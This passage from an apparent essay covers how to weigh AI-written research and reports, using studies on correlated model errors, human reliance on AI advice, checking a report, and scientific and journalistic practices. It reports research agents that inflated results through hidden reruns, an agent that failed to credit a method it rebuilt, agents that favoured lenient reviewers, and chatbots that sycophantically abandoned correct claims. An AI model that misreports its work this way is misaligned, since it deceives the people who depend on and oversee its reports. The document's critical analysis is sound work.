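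Picking models from different companies or families reduces shared errors only a little. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined more than 350 models and found that those from the same company shared somewhat more errors, but so did pairs of more accurate models, whoever made them. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* found no clear difference in shared errors between models of the same family and other models. Strong and weak models do make different errors. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, adding five small open models to six leading ones made the panel equivalent to 3.8 independent judges, up from 1.9. Yet a majority vote of GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 was more accurate than a vote of all 11 models, because the small models were often wrong.

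### Results picked from many attempts

A result's weight also depends on how many analyses the agent ran. Suppose a planned test detects a real effect 80% of the time and reports a nonexistent one 5% of the time. Its likelihood ratio is 16, so a positive result raises the probability of a hypothesis from 10% to 64%. Now suppose the agent analyses the data in ten ways and reports any positive result. If the analyses are independent, it will almost always detect a real effect, but it will also report a nonexistent one 40% of the time. The ratio falls to about 2.5, and the probability rises only to 22%. Analyses of the same data overlap, so the result usually loses less weight than this, but a reader who doesn't know how many analyses the agent ran can't tell how much less.

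Searching through many different hypotheses also weakens a result, because most hypotheses in an indiscriminate search are probably false, so the reader should start from a lower probability. If the agent tests each of 1,000 policies once, each test is as strong as before, but a positive result would raise a 1% chance that a policy works to only 14%.

Selection doesn't weaken a checked proof or any other result that people can check on its own. For example, anyone can confirm the factors of a large number by multiplying them.

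### Goldman's tests for experts

Readers rarely know a system's likelihood ratio, so they have to estimate it from other signs. Goldman lists five kinds of evidence that a novice can use to judge experts: their arguments, agreement from other experts, appraisals by people qualified to rate them, their interests and biases, and their track records. Agreement among AI systems is weak evidence because they share errors. The other four kinds vary in how well they apply to AI systems.

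Arguments are hard for a novice to assess directly, because many of the premises are what Goldman calls esoteric, meaning that only a specialist can tell whether they are true. A novice can still notice that one expert answers every objection while the other never does. Goldman warns against relying on quick, smooth answers, because skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses can give them too. Fluency is an even weaker sign of expertise in a language model, since models write fluently about subjects they get wrong. A better test is to look for strong objections to a report and see whether it answers them.

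An appraisal of an AI system is useful if competent people have tested the same version on the same kind of work. A rating from another AI system deserves less weight. When Kim and colleagues used one model to grade other models' answers, it overstated the accuracy of weaker models because it marked wrong answers as correct when it had made the same mistakes. It also understated the accuracy of stronger models.

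Evidence about a source's interests is often the easiest to find. Goldman cites a study of research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the reports funded by nonprofits reached unfavourable conclusions but only 5% of those funded by drug companies did. The reader of an AI-written report should find out who commissioned it, who developed the system and whether either would have published the opposite result. Goldman points out that a bias that runs through a whole field is much harder for a novice to detect, and a bias in the training data that most models share would be similarly hard to detect.

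Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence a novice can get about an expert. Novices can check some of an expert's earlier answers themselves, because a claim that takes expertise to judge at one time can be obvious later. Most people in 2001 could not work out whether Santa Fe would have a solar eclipse on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on that day will be able to see whether it happens. An expert who keeps making such predictions correctly must know something that novices don't.

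Readers of an AI report can often test the system's reliability themselves, unlike a juror, who can't research the records of two rival witnesses in the middle of a trial. They can ask the same system ten questions from their own field and mark the answers in a few minutes. The questions should be about as hard as those in the report, since a system that answers textbook questions correctly may still fail at original research.

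### How people weigh AI advice

Experiments have found both over-reliance on AI advice, where people follow it even though it is wrong, and under-reliance, where they reject it even though it is right.

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested whether people learn from a system's track record. In one experiment, 420 students answered 30 questions on subjects such as physics and probability, then received advice on five of them from an AI assistant. Some students had a conversation with the assistant, and others saw only a one-line hint. On the first four questions, the assistant argued for the right answer every time or for the wrong answer every time. On the fifth, it always argued against an answer that the student had got right with an average confidence of 95%. The table gives the share of students in the conversation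 groups who switched to the wrong answer:

| | After four right answers | After four wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Students learned the correct answer each time | 67% | 21% |
| Students did not learn it | 38% | 48% |

The students who learned the correct answers adjusted sensibly. It was reasonable to switch after seeing the assistant get four out of four, although those who did ended up wrong. Without feedback, it made no significant difference if the assistant had been wrong every time. In an earlier experiment, which gave no feedback and used the questions students were least sure about, an assistant that had been wrong four times persuaded 89% of them, and one that had been right four times persuaded 90%.

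Trust started high and fell only when students saw evidence of errors. The model, GPT-4.5, was old and had instructions to persuade, so ordinary use may be less misleading. But readers of long-range forecasts and policy analyses rarely get quick feedback, so they belong in the bottom row of the table.

Seeing AI advice can also raise people's confidence more than their accuracy. In *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* (2025), an experiment with 1,364 people, those who saw a model's answer and its stated confidence went from 62% to 70% in accuracy and from 69% to 85% in their own confidence. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) found this suppression even when the advice was wrong and people earned money for accuracy.

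Experts sometimes give AI advice too little weight. Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, cite research in which radiologists did so with advice on X-rays. In their own experiment, 377 Americans judged from photos whether people were over 21, then saw an AI recommendation and could revise their answers. Under Bayes' theorem, a recommendation should move people most when they are unsure. One with a likelihood ratio of 4.5 should take someone from 50% to 82%, but only from 2% to 8%. The participants instead moved furthest when the AI contradicted a strong belief.

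People may also like AI advice without acting on it. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026) describes an experiment with 572 participants, some of whom acted as advisors. The rest decided how to split a possible £97 lottery prize between themselves and a malaria charity, either alone or after discussing it with ChatGPT-5.5 or a human advisor. They preferred the AI's advice to the human's, but neither changed how much they gave. This was a choice about values, and people may be easier to sway on questions of fact.

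### What improves reliance and what doesn't

Longer explanations make people more confident in a model's answer but no better at judging whether it is right. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked 301 people to estimate the chance that a model's answer was right. Some explanations ran to about 100 words, while others gave only the answer and a phrase such as "I am somewhat sure". Participants were more confident after reading the long explanations. Given one right and one wrong answer, they rated the right one higher 54% of the time with long explanations and 57% with the bare phrase, where guessing would give 50%. The models' internal confidence, which participants could not see, was higher for the right answer about 75% of the time or more.

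Steyvers and colleagues compared ordinary explanations with cases in which the model's wording matched its internal confidence, sounding unsure when confidence was low and sure when it was high. In the matched cases, people's estimates of whether the model was right were better calibrated and separated right answers from wrong ones more often. Their own answers were no more accurate, probably because they had no better answer to replace a doubtful one. When participants in the multiple-choice experiments overruled the model, they were right 33% of the time, while the model had been right on 39% of those questions.

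Showing how a system reached its conclusion can also mislead people. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026), 240 people judged used-car prices with advice from an AI system that combined an assessment of the photos with one of the specifications. The researchers chose the cars so that the system was right 75% of the time whether or not the two assessments agreed, which meant that agreement gave no information about whether the advice was right. People still followed the advice more often when they could see that the assessments agreed, even when it was wrong. Seeing a disagreement had no effect on how often they followed it.

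Showing people the evidence does not seem to be enough either. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023), people who checked claims using retrieved passages or AI explanations were on average more than 60% confident in the judgements they got wrong. Kovach and colleagues told half their participants how accurate the AI was, and the same patterns of updating appeared in both halves.

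Prompt feedback on whether the advice was right has the best evidence behind it. Mishra and colleagues also cite research showing that people over-rely less when accepting the advice takes effort, and that they rely more sensibly on claims they can verify. Writing down an answer before seeing the advice is an easy precaution, but it can't be enough, because everyone in the experiments by Jones and colleagues did this.

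### How to check a report in an hour

Suppose an official has an hour to check an AI-written report with 200 claims about a proposed carbon tax. The official should spend the first ten minutes finding the claims the conclusion depends on, often fewer than ten, by asking of each claim whether the decision would change if it were false.

A rough score can decide which to check first:

priority = chance the claim is wrong × harm if it is wrong / minutes needed to check it

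| Claim | Chance it is wrong | Harm (0–100) | Minutes | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A cited study found that a similar tax cut factory jobs by 1% | 15% | 80 | 8 | 1.5 |
| Factories employed 2.6 million people last year | 5% | 20 | 2 | 0.5 |
| The tax in that study caused the job losses | 40% | 100 | 300 | 0.13 |
| The country's first energy tax dates from 1993 | 5% | 1 | 2 | 0.025 |

The figures are guesses, and only their order matters. The causal claim is the most likely to be wrong and would do the most harm if it were, but nobody can settle it in an hour. The official should mark it as unchecked and send it to an economist.

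To check a claim, a reader has to open the source. Karnatak, Van Kleek and Shadbolt (2026), in *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI*, argue that a citation is not enough unless readers can tell whether the source supports the specific claim. The official should find the 1% in the study and confirm that it refers to factory jobs in the right country and period, because most of the unsupported numbers that Alfaqeeh and colleagues found were real figures used in the wrong place.

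Twenty minutes should go to ten claims drawn at random from the whole report. The important claims can't serve as this sample, because an agent may have taken more care over them. Suppose the official thinks the report is equally likely to be careful, with 2% of its claims wrong, or careless, with 20% wrong. The sample would then imply:

| Errors in ten claims | Chance the report is careful | Errors to expect in the other 190 |
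|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88% | 8 |
| 1 | 38% | 25 |
| 2 | 5% | 36 |

One error is therefore a reason to distrust the rest of the report, and two are a reason to send it back. A sample with no errors is only moderately reassuring, because if the official had no idea of the error rate beforehand, ten correct claims would not rule out a rate as high as 25%.

These figures assume that errors are scattered at random, so the official should also find out what caused each one. If the agent misread a column in a table, every number from that table is suspect, but the rest of the report may be fine. If the errors all favour the report's conclusion, the official should look for more of the same kind. If the report describes a check that the agent never ran, the official should not trust anything that depends on the agent's own account of its work until someone has verified it from the files.

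Another AI system can help with the search. Its agreement adds little, but if it objects that a table gives 0.1% where the report has 1%, the official can check the table.

When the hour is up, the causal claim will still be unchecked. The official can reasonably make a decision that would be sensible even if the claim were false, such as starting the tax at a low rate that the government can change once the economist has reported.

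## Which scientific practices carry over to AI research

An hour of checking can catch some of the mistakes in a finished report. Scientists have practices for catching mistakes earlier, but they designed those practices for people, who work slowly and have careers to protect. The five practices that matter most for AI research are preregistration, replication, peer review, disclosure of methods and credit to earlier work.

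### Preregistration and reporting every attempt

Scientists who analyse their data in many ways and publish the most exciting result will often publish a fluke. Preregistration guards against this by having scientists file a plan, before they collect data, that states what they will test and how. Readers can later compare the plan with the paper. The practice still relies on honesty, because a scientist can privately run an extra analysis, dislike the answer and never mention it.

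Research agents report selectively too. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes InnovationEval, which tests whether agents can invent a training method for language models as good as a recently published human one. The research institute Epoch AI gave Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 hours each on GPUs, the chips that train AI models. Neither model had seen the human paper or had internet access. Fable 5's method brought no improvement. GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gains on a generous count, but 15% after Epoch AI allowed for its slower training.

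Both models overstated their results by repeating almost identical training runs many times and, as Alfaqeeh and colleagues note, submitting the best result for each data set. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved copies of the model). It mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, and GPT-5.6 Sol did not mention its reruns at all. Owen and Bye are unsure how far this was intentional cheating, but the transcripts show that both models recognised the reruns would inflate their scores.

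The inflation can be large. Suppose a method has no effect and scores 70 on average on each of four data sets, and each score varies by chance with a standard deviation of 1. If an agent runs the method 20 times and reports the run with the best overall average, it will report about 70.9. If it picks the best run separately for each data set, it will report an average of about 71.9, an apparent gain of nearly two points.

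Selection can also exaggerate a real improvement. In *A Multi-Agent LLM System for Automated Tuning of Specialized Neural Network Models* (2026), agents searched for better ways to set up a network that solves a physics equation. One set-up had an error of 0.00066 during the search. When the researchers retrained it ten times, the error was larger every time, but the average was still less than a hundredth of the original network's error.

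Epoch AI caught the reruns because it could read the agents' transcripts. The rule is easier to enforce on agents than on people, because an agent confined to one computer system can't run experiments elsewhere, and the system can log every run automatically. An editor can then compare the number of runs in the log with the number in the paper. The people in charge could still start 50 agents and submit only the log of the one that happened to get the best result, but computing bills would help expose this. If a project paid for 3,000 GPU-hours and its logs account for 1,900, an auditor can ask about the other 1,100.

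A fixed plan suits agents less well, because they often make progress by trying something, looking at the result and changing course. A protocol in *The Agentic Scientist* (2026) allows for this, but the researchers fix the main comparison and the scoring rules before the agents begin searching. Once an agent chooses a final candidate, the candidate is retrained from scratch and tested on problems kept sealed until then. Failed runs count towards the result.

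Agents can also make a small prediction before each step. One agent in *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) logged 15 experiments, with the change it made and its hypothesis for each. Automatic time stamps could confirm that an agent wrote down each hypothesis before it saw the result. But they can't show that the result was new to the agent, because it may have been in the model's training data. The sealed tests therefore need data that is unpublished or newer than the model.

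### Replication

Scientists repeat one another's experiments to find out whether a result came from chance, a mistake or some detail missing from the paper. This is slow work for people, but agents can do much of it cheaply when the experiment needs only a computer. Inherent Laboratories trains agents to do this in *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (2026), using 310 tasks drawn from 100 papers. In each task, the agent gets a paper with one graph missing and must recreate it by running the experiments.

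A cheap rerun may simply repeat the original mistake. A replication is independent of a particular mistake if whatever caused it the first time would be unlikely to cause it again. How much a replication can reveal therefore depends on what the second team changes:

| What the second team changes | What the replication can reveal |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Results that the code and data don't produce |
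| The random seed | A lucky run |
| The code, rewritten from the paper's description | Programming errors and missing details |
| The data | A result that holds only for the original data |
| The method | A flaw in the design, such as an unfair comparison |

Testing on new data can reveal problems that no number of reruns on the original data would show. In *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), AI coding agents improved a program using one year's data, but the gains shrank by two-thirds on data from a later year.

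Who does the replication matters as well as how it is designed. A second copy of the same model can rerun code well enough but is a poor check on reasoning, because two answers from one model tend to share errors. The replicator should therefore be a different model or a person, and should not see the original code or conclusion before finishing.

People and AI systems can each catch mistakes the other missed. The physicist Suvrat Raju and colleagues collected 50 unpublished problems in theoretical physics, each about a day's work for a leading researcher. They first judged that GPT-6 Astra had solved nearly 90% of them, according to unwire.hk's *GPT-6 Astra 做未公開物理題 50 題答對 49 題兼挑出人手答案錯處* (2026). When they gave the model the human answers to compare with its own, it pointed out subtle errors in some. After rechecking, they credited it with 49 of the 50. Andreas Karch of the University of Texas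 at Austin, who wrote one of the flawed answers, now has the model check one of his old papers every day. It has comments on almost all of them, though these don't necessarily point to mistakes.

Agents could replicate their own results before building on them, but they often don't. *Open-Endedness Bench* (2026) examined the logs of agents that were trying to train a small language model faster. When an agent concluded that an experiment had set a new best result, it was right only 16% of the time, yet later experiments built on 91% of these supposed improvements. On a chip-design task, the figures were 29% and 52%.

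Some agents are more careful. The company Prime Intellect gave agents a slightly wrong estimate of how much results varied by chance in a similar task. In 62 of about 100 attempts, the agent measured the variation for itself, and these attempts were concentrated near the top of the results table. In 42, it also found that results change a little even with the same settings and the same seed, because of how GPUs work. A replication rule therefore has to allow for small differences in results.

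One rerun is rarely enough to settle a close comparison. *Identical Runs, Different Results* estimates that researchers would need about 21 runs of each version to detect the effect of one model upgrade, and between 39 and 113 to distinguish the agents it compared. Few human teams could repeat a study 100 times, but a journal could reasonably ask this of agents when the runs are cheap.

Outsiders can't repeat an AI system's work if they can't use the system. Chesterman and Loy (2026), in *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, warn that universities find it increasingly hard to reproduce or contest results from companies' private models. The problem is less serious if the company publishes the agent's code and data, since others can then test the result without rerunning the model.

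### Peer review

*A Vision for the Future of an AI-Integrated Research Ecosystem* (Dougherty and Kiesler, 2026) describes three purposes of peer review. Reviewers check whether a paper's claims hold up, help decide whether to publish it, and advise its authors on improving it. Their decisions are inconsistent. When two committees at the AI conference NeurIPS judged the same 166 papers, they disagreed about 43. A different committee would have accepted only about half of the papers that appeared at the conference.

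AI is adding to reviewers' work. Dougherty and Kiesler cite an analysis of 2.5 million papers that found about 147,000 AI-invented references in 2025 alone. Agents can write papers far faster than people can read them. In 12 weeks from August to November 2026, agents in 35 laboratories produced 936 studies, according to *Почти тысяча ИИ-агентов за 3 месяца создала научное сообщество с собственным журналом* (2026). Reviewing them all would take about six years of full-time work if three people each spent four hours on every study.

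One of those laboratories started a journal in which agents were the authors, editors and reviewers. According to Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists' outputs 'less novel' than human work*, the journal's reviewers ran the code on the original data and found flaws that AI reviewers had missed when they read only the text. In a blind comparison from the same project, two AI judges gave 202 of the agents' papers an average of 9.02 out of 10 for experimental rigour, compared with 7.00 for similar human papers. If these judges also read only the text, they may have rewarded a thorough description of the methods without noticing mistakes in the code, so the rigour scores are somewhat doubtful. The human papers scored higher for novelty, and 89% of them introduced a new method, concept or problem setting, compared with 20% of the agents' papers.

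AI reviewers can find real problems without getting the author to fix them. *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment*, in R&D World, describes an experiment in which two agents worked for six days on questions from unpublished human papers. The researchers who wrote those papers then reviewed the agents' two papers and rejected both, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. AI reviewers had already raised many of the same objections, but the agents mostly continued in the same directions. The AI reviewers were also too lenient. One agent's own reviews mostly returned a "weak reject" for work that the experts rejected outright. When outside review tools disagreed, the agents gave too much weight to the most lenient one and cited it in their final reports. Two papers are a small sample, but a journal can easily prevent agents from favoring the most lenient tool by choosing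 the review tool itself.

A journal should also consider which company made the AI judge. Alfaqeeh and colleagues had a second judge, from a different company than the first, regrade 30 agent papers. The second judge was more lenient, especially towards papers by Anthropic's models. This is consistent with a judge favouring its own company's models. It may have been chance, but human reviewers have to declare conflicts of interest on weaker grounds. A model from a company with no stake in the paper would be safer.

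Judging which research is worth doing seems to be harder for models than finding errors. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested this in *TASTE*, using proposals for AI safety research written by Claude Opus 4.6. Experienced researchers scored the proposals from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs of proposals in which one scored at least two points higher than the other and the researchers felt strongly confident. They estimate that other researchers would choose the higher-scoring proposal 77% of the time. Claude Fable 5, the best model, chose it 60% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

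The test has several weaknesses:

- **Size.** With 92 pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about ten percentage points either way.
- **Selected pairs.** Researchers agreed only 53% of the time before the discussions, so 77% describes the clearest cases and not ordinary peer review.
- **Effort.** A commenter on the LessWrong version of *TASTE* objected that neither the researchers nor the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion.

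Fable 5 also did better, at 69%, on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. If those 74 are among the 92 pairs, it chose correctly in only about four of the other 18. Baig and colleagues found some evidence that when two proposals answer the same question, models give too much weight to how closely each one answers it, even though a proposal that answers its question exactly can still be a poor use of a year.

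Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance on this test, although they were among the best models on general tests of AI agents. These results are also uncertain, but they don't support the idea that general improvements in AI automatically improve this kind of judgement.

Models are improving quickly at planning experiments, where the results give them feedback. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured how much computing time models needed to match human experts on eight AI research problems. The models had to design a series of experiments and draw conclusions from each before choosing the next. By this measure, the best models' efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months from 2023 until then. So an AI reviewer's suggestion for an extra experiment may deserve more attention than its opinion that a topic is unimportant.

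### Disclosure

To judge a result and look for likely mistakes, readers need to know how scientists reached it. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a large publisher of computer science research, recently changed what authors have to disclose about AI. According to Dougherty and Kiesler, authors no longer have to report that AI helped with the writing. But if they used AI in the research itself, such as to design an experiment, select data or write code, they must describe this in detail in the methods section.

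The ACM's rule sensibly lets researchers leave out AI help with drafting, because help with prose rarely changes whether a result is true. For example, Alfaqeeh and colleagues disclose that they used Claude to help write analysis code, to draft and edit the paper, and to check their labels against their labelling rules. Under the ACM's rule they could leave out the drafting, but readers would still need to know about the label check, because the labels are the study's main evidence and Claude models wrote some of the papers it examined.

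Editors have trouble enforcing such rules because people are bad at telling AI-written text from human writing. Chesterman and Loy cite a 2024 article in a peer-reviewed materials science journal that began, "Certainly, here is a possible introduction for your topic". If the authors, reviewers and editors all missed something that obvious, they would probably miss an undisclosed use of AI in the data analysis. Editors also can't rely on agents to disclose their own methods, as the hidden reruns in InnovationEval show.

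Dougherty and Kiesler propose building disclosure into paper submission systems. Each paper would carry a machine-readable record of what AI did. A short form for each tool would state its intended use, performance in tests and known limits. They know of no widely accepted standard for such records. For work by research agents, software could fill in most of the record from the logs, but it would miss anything the authors did elsewhere, such as asking a separate chatbot which hypothesis to test.

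### Credit to earlier work

Citations credit the people who had an idea first and help readers find the evidence for it. People sometimes leave them out through ignorance or rivalry. An AI model may instead have learned an idea in training without any record of its source.

Agents can credit a source when they can see it. In *Athanor* (2026), four agents worked on a shared training project. Within six hours of Agent 3 first using a new technique, all four were using it, and two of the others credited Agent 3 in their notes. The agents began sharing their work only after the operator told them that the team's result would count, so their instructions may matter as much as their ability to trace an idea.

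In InnovationEval, both of the agents' write-ups barely acknowledged existing research, even where the models' reasoning showed that they had drawn on it. Epoch AI later tested GPT-6 Astra, which had probably read the human paper in training. It got the highest score by partly rebuilding the published method. It also searched the code it had been given for the method's name, but its write-up never mentioned the method. A reviewer with the logs could have found that search in seconds.

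Credit is harder to settle when the earlier work is unpublished. Suppose some biologists discuss an unpublished finding with a chatbot, and the chatbot's developer later announces that its research agents have found the same thing. The developer may have used the biologists' idea, or its agents may have made the discovery independently.

An independent verifier could read the instructions people gave the agents, and check the training data and the records of who opened the biologists' conversations. The rule that journal reviewers must not use what they learn from a rival's manuscript is a closer model than ordinary citation rules, which would not help because there would be no published paper to cite. AI companies that do their own research while scientists confide in their products need a similar rule, and outsiders need a way to confirm that the companies follow it.

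### Which practices transfer

Reporting every attempt is the practice that carries over best, and it could work better for agents than it has for people. A journal could start by requiring an automatic log and a computing bill with every experimental paper by an agent. Replication also carries over, provided that editors ask what the second team changed and not just how many agents agreed.

Peer review and credit need larger changes. AI reviewers should run the code and check the references, which would leave people more time to judge whether the question was worth asking. Since a model may be unable to identify the sources of its ideas, someone should use a different system to search for earlier work after the agent has finished. That system should be given the result but not the agent's account of what is new about it.

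Two parts of the old practices do not carry over to AI research. A detailed plan fixed in advance would stop agents from learning as they go, so a sealed final test should replace it. A signed statement about how AI contributed is easy to get wrong and hard to check, so editors should accept one only for work that the logs can't cover.

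## Which practices of journalism and intelligence analysis carry over

Scientists can usually wait for another experiment before drawing a conclusion, but journalists and intelligence analysts often have to publish while events are still unfolding. Some of their questions, such as why a government changed its mind, may never get a final answer. Much of the analysis people want from AI systems is of this kind. Both professions have rules for making fewer mistakes under these conditions, and AI systems can follow some of them without much human help.

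### Reporting rules an AI system can follow

Reporters are supposed to go to the primary source, such as a court's judgment rather than another paper's story about it. This prevents the mistakes that build up as people retell a story. AI systems can read public documents much faster than reporters can, but they don't always use the right one. In *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact reports asking leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks in 2026. One question was how many migrants had reached the UK in small boats in the first half of the year. On 4 August Gemini answered 12,210, according to TRT Haber's *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu*. Full Fact worked out that Gemini had taken the total up to 1 August, 14,526, and subtracted July's 2,316 arrivals, so its answer wrongly included the arrivals on 1 August.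 Gemini could have used the official figure for January to June instead.

An AI system can cite a source without using it. *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) is a large study of chatbots by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union, an association of public broadcasters. In it, the Finnish broadcaster Yle complained of "ceremonial citations", which make an answer look well researched but don't support its claims.

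Developers can limit a system to sources that people have vetted. ChatEurope (2026), a chatbot run by a group of European media organisations, answers only from its partners' articles and links to them. Its team says this works well when the articles contain the answer. The fastest model left out details from the articles, so the team switched to a slower one.

Reporters also look for a second independent source, so that one person's mistake or lie doesn't become news. Ten outlets that repeat the same post count as one source. In October 2026 a video clip, probably altered with AI, made an unfounded accusation against a candidate for the US Senate. Three AI tools from Google and Microsoft repeated the accusation, according to AFP's *Spewing US election falsehoods, AI chatbots face scrutiny*. An AI system could trace each report to its origin and decline to state a claim as fact until it found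 two separate origins. This is harder when the origin is an unnamed official, whom a reporter might be able to telephone.

When a newspaper gets a fact wrong, it is supposed to publish a dated note of what it changed. Otherwise people who read the first version go on believing it, and nobody can see how often the paper makes mistakes. Chatbots usually just start giving a different answer. AFP found that the same tools cited fact-checkers once they had exposed the clip, but that didn't help anyone who had asked earlier. In Full Fact's test, several chatbots correctly dated England's last major football trophy to 2025 on some days and wrongly to 2022 on others.

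AI companies could correct mistakes better than newspapers do. A newspaper doesn't know who read a particular paragraph, but a chatbot's developer often has a record of who received a wrong answer and could send them a correction. For a published report, a research agent could keep every version online and list the changes.

### Reporting rules that need a person

Newspapers have an editor check each story because writers overlook their own mistakes. A second AI model can do part of this job, but it may make the same errors as the first. Human editors can miss errors too. In late 2022 the technology site CNET began publishing finance articles that an AI tool had drafted and its editors had reviewed. One article said that $10,000 in a savings account paying 3% interest would earn $10,300 in a year, when the right figure is $300. After other journalists pointed out mistakes, CNET paused the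 project, reviewed all 77 articles and corrected 41 of them, adding a note to the savings article that explained the error. An editor checking only the prose could easily miss that error, but redoing the sum would have caught it.

Reporters are also expected to contact the people they write about before publishing. This catches mistakes that only those people would notice and makes a one-sided story less likely. AFP describes a test in which Claude was asked why voters should elect Don Davis, a congressman from North Carolina. Claude confused him with someone else and listed "former school superintendent" among his credentials, a mistake his office could have quickly pointed out.

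A research agent can email questions to a congressman's office and include the reply. But a reporter also has to judge whether an evasive reply is hiding something, and sometimes has to promise a source confidentiality. An agent can't make that promise by itself if its developer keeps a log of everything it reads. People who feel that a story has treated them unfairly also need someone to complain to, and at a newspaper an editor would have to deal with the complaint. In the EBU study, ChatGPT wrongly said that Merseyside Police had reopened a murder investigation after a man's exoneration, when they had reopened it while his appeal was under way. A BBC journalist called this "materially unfair" to the police and said it would lead to an editorial complaint.

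Good newspapers try to keep their owners' and advertisers' interests out of their reporting. An AI system's answers could similarly favour its developer or the developer's business partners. Researchers at the think tank IPPR found that The Guardian, which OpenAI pays for the use of its journalism, supplied 27% of ChatGPT's citations of news publishers, more than any other outlet. That doesn't show the payment had any effect, because The Guardian was also Gemini's most-cited publisher, at 37%. *AI answers cite 'narrow range' of top newsbrands* (Tobitt, 2026) reports that IPPR wants AI companies to tell users how they select sources. A system can disclose its developer's commercial deals, but it can't certify that its training was free of commercial influence, so outsiders have to test that, preferably several with different politics.

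### The American intelligence standard

In October 2002 American intelligence agencies issued an estimate of Iraq's weapons programmes that expressed confidence in its judgements without explaining the basis for that confidence. The analysis was flawed, and searchers never found the weapons. The US National Intelligence University says this estimate and the attacks of 11 September 2001 led Congress to require reviews of how well analysts express uncertainty. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence put the requirement into Intelligence Community Directive 203 (ICD 203) in 2007 and revised it in 2015.

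The revised directive, ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), requires analysts to separate evidence, assumptions and judgements. Suppose an analyst has a satellite photo of 40 lorries near a border, which is evidence. The analyst might assume that the lorries are carrying fuel, and judge that an army is about to move. If the lorries are actually carrying grain, the photo is still accurate but the judgement loses its support. Analysts must therefore state any assumption their argument depends on and explain what would follow if it were wrong.

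They must also assess plausible alternatives, such as a relief operation or a bluff, and name signs that would make each more or less likely. This is especially important when the evidence is uncertain or an unlikely event would have serious consequences.

Words such as "likely" mean different things to different people, so ICD 203 gives them fixed ranges:

| Term | Alternative term | Probability |
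|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | Remote | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | Highly improbable | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | Improbable | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | Roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| Likely | Probable | 55–80% |
| Very likely | Highly probable | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | Nearly certain | 95–99% |

AI researchers usually call a stated probability "confidence". ICD 203 calls it likelihood, and uses "confidence" for how well founded a judgement is, including the amount and quality of the evidence. An analyst might put a 60% chance on a coup because of ten years of good reporting from inside the army, or because of one rumour. One phone call could completely change the estimate based on the rumour, so a government that is able to wait for more information has more reason to wait in that case. ICD 203 forbids analysts to state a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, because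 readers confuse them.

An AI system might write, for example, "Given the poor harvest, the government may well restrict wheat exports soon." Here is an invented version that follows the standard:

> The government is likely (55–80%) to ban wheat exports before 1 July. It is unlikely (20–45%) to tax exports instead, and very unlikely (5–20%) to do neither. The agriculture ministry's January figures show stocks 30% lower than a year earlier, and the minister said in a speech on 3 March that a ban was under consideration. This judgement assumes that the government will not buy large amounts of wheat abroad. A large import contract would be a reason to revise the judgement, because it would make a ban unlikely. Confidence in the judgement is low because it relies on one speech and old stock figures.

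Unlike the original, the new version contains a prediction that anyone can check on 1 July. It is also many times longer, so an AI system should write this way only about judgements that a decision depends on.

The probability ranges assigned to words like "likely" are too wide for some decisions. Someone who should act only if the probability is above 75% can't tell from "likely" whether to act. The Cipher Brief's *Intelligence Reform Should Include an Updated Probability Yardstick* calls for a new scale. An AI system can avoid the problem by giving a number as well as the word, which also makes the system's calibration easier to test.

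A program can check much of this format, such as whether "likely" always comes with a range. It is less able to detect when the system has presented an assumption as evidence, so a human analyst still needs to check the main judgements for this.

ICD 203 also forbids analysts to shape a judgement to suit a particular audience, which chatbots often do. IBTimes UK's *All 15 AI Models Eventually Agreed with False Climate Claims* describes a study by University College London for UNESCO, the UN's education and science agency. All 15 models in one experiment gave up correct statements about the climate when users kept disagreeing. When a model switched to a wrong answer, it did so at the first mild objection in eight out of ten cases. Under ICD 203, an analyst who changes a major judgement must explain what new information or reasoning led to the change, and a user's displeasure does not count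 as either. A ministry could test whether a system tailors its answers to its audience by asking the same question twice, once as a supporter of a policy and once as an opponent.

### What broadcasters found in 2025

For the EBU and BBC study, 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries asked the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity the same 30 news questions in May and June 2025. Their journalists graded 2,709 answers in 14 languages and found at least one significant problem in 45% of them. Sourcing problems were the most common, at 31% of answers, followed by accuracy problems at 20% and missing context at 14%. Gemini had significant sourcing problems in 72% of its answers, while no other assistant exceeded 24%.

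Of the answers that contained direct quotations, 12% had significant problems with those quotations. For example, a British union leader said that members "can't afford to have savage pay cuts", but Perplexity quoted her as saying that they "cannot withstand drastic pay reductions". Although the meaning is similar, a newspaper should not print the second version as her words.

The broadcasters had an interest in the result, because chatbots compete with them for audiences. They also told the chatbots to use their material where possible, which may have led Gemini to credit them with claims it had found elsewhere. Even so, the BBC's figures suggest quick improvement. The share of answers with a significant problem fell from 51% to 37% in about six months, although the first round used paid versions of some chatbots and the second used free versions. The share with significant accuracy problems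 fell less, from 31% to 25%.

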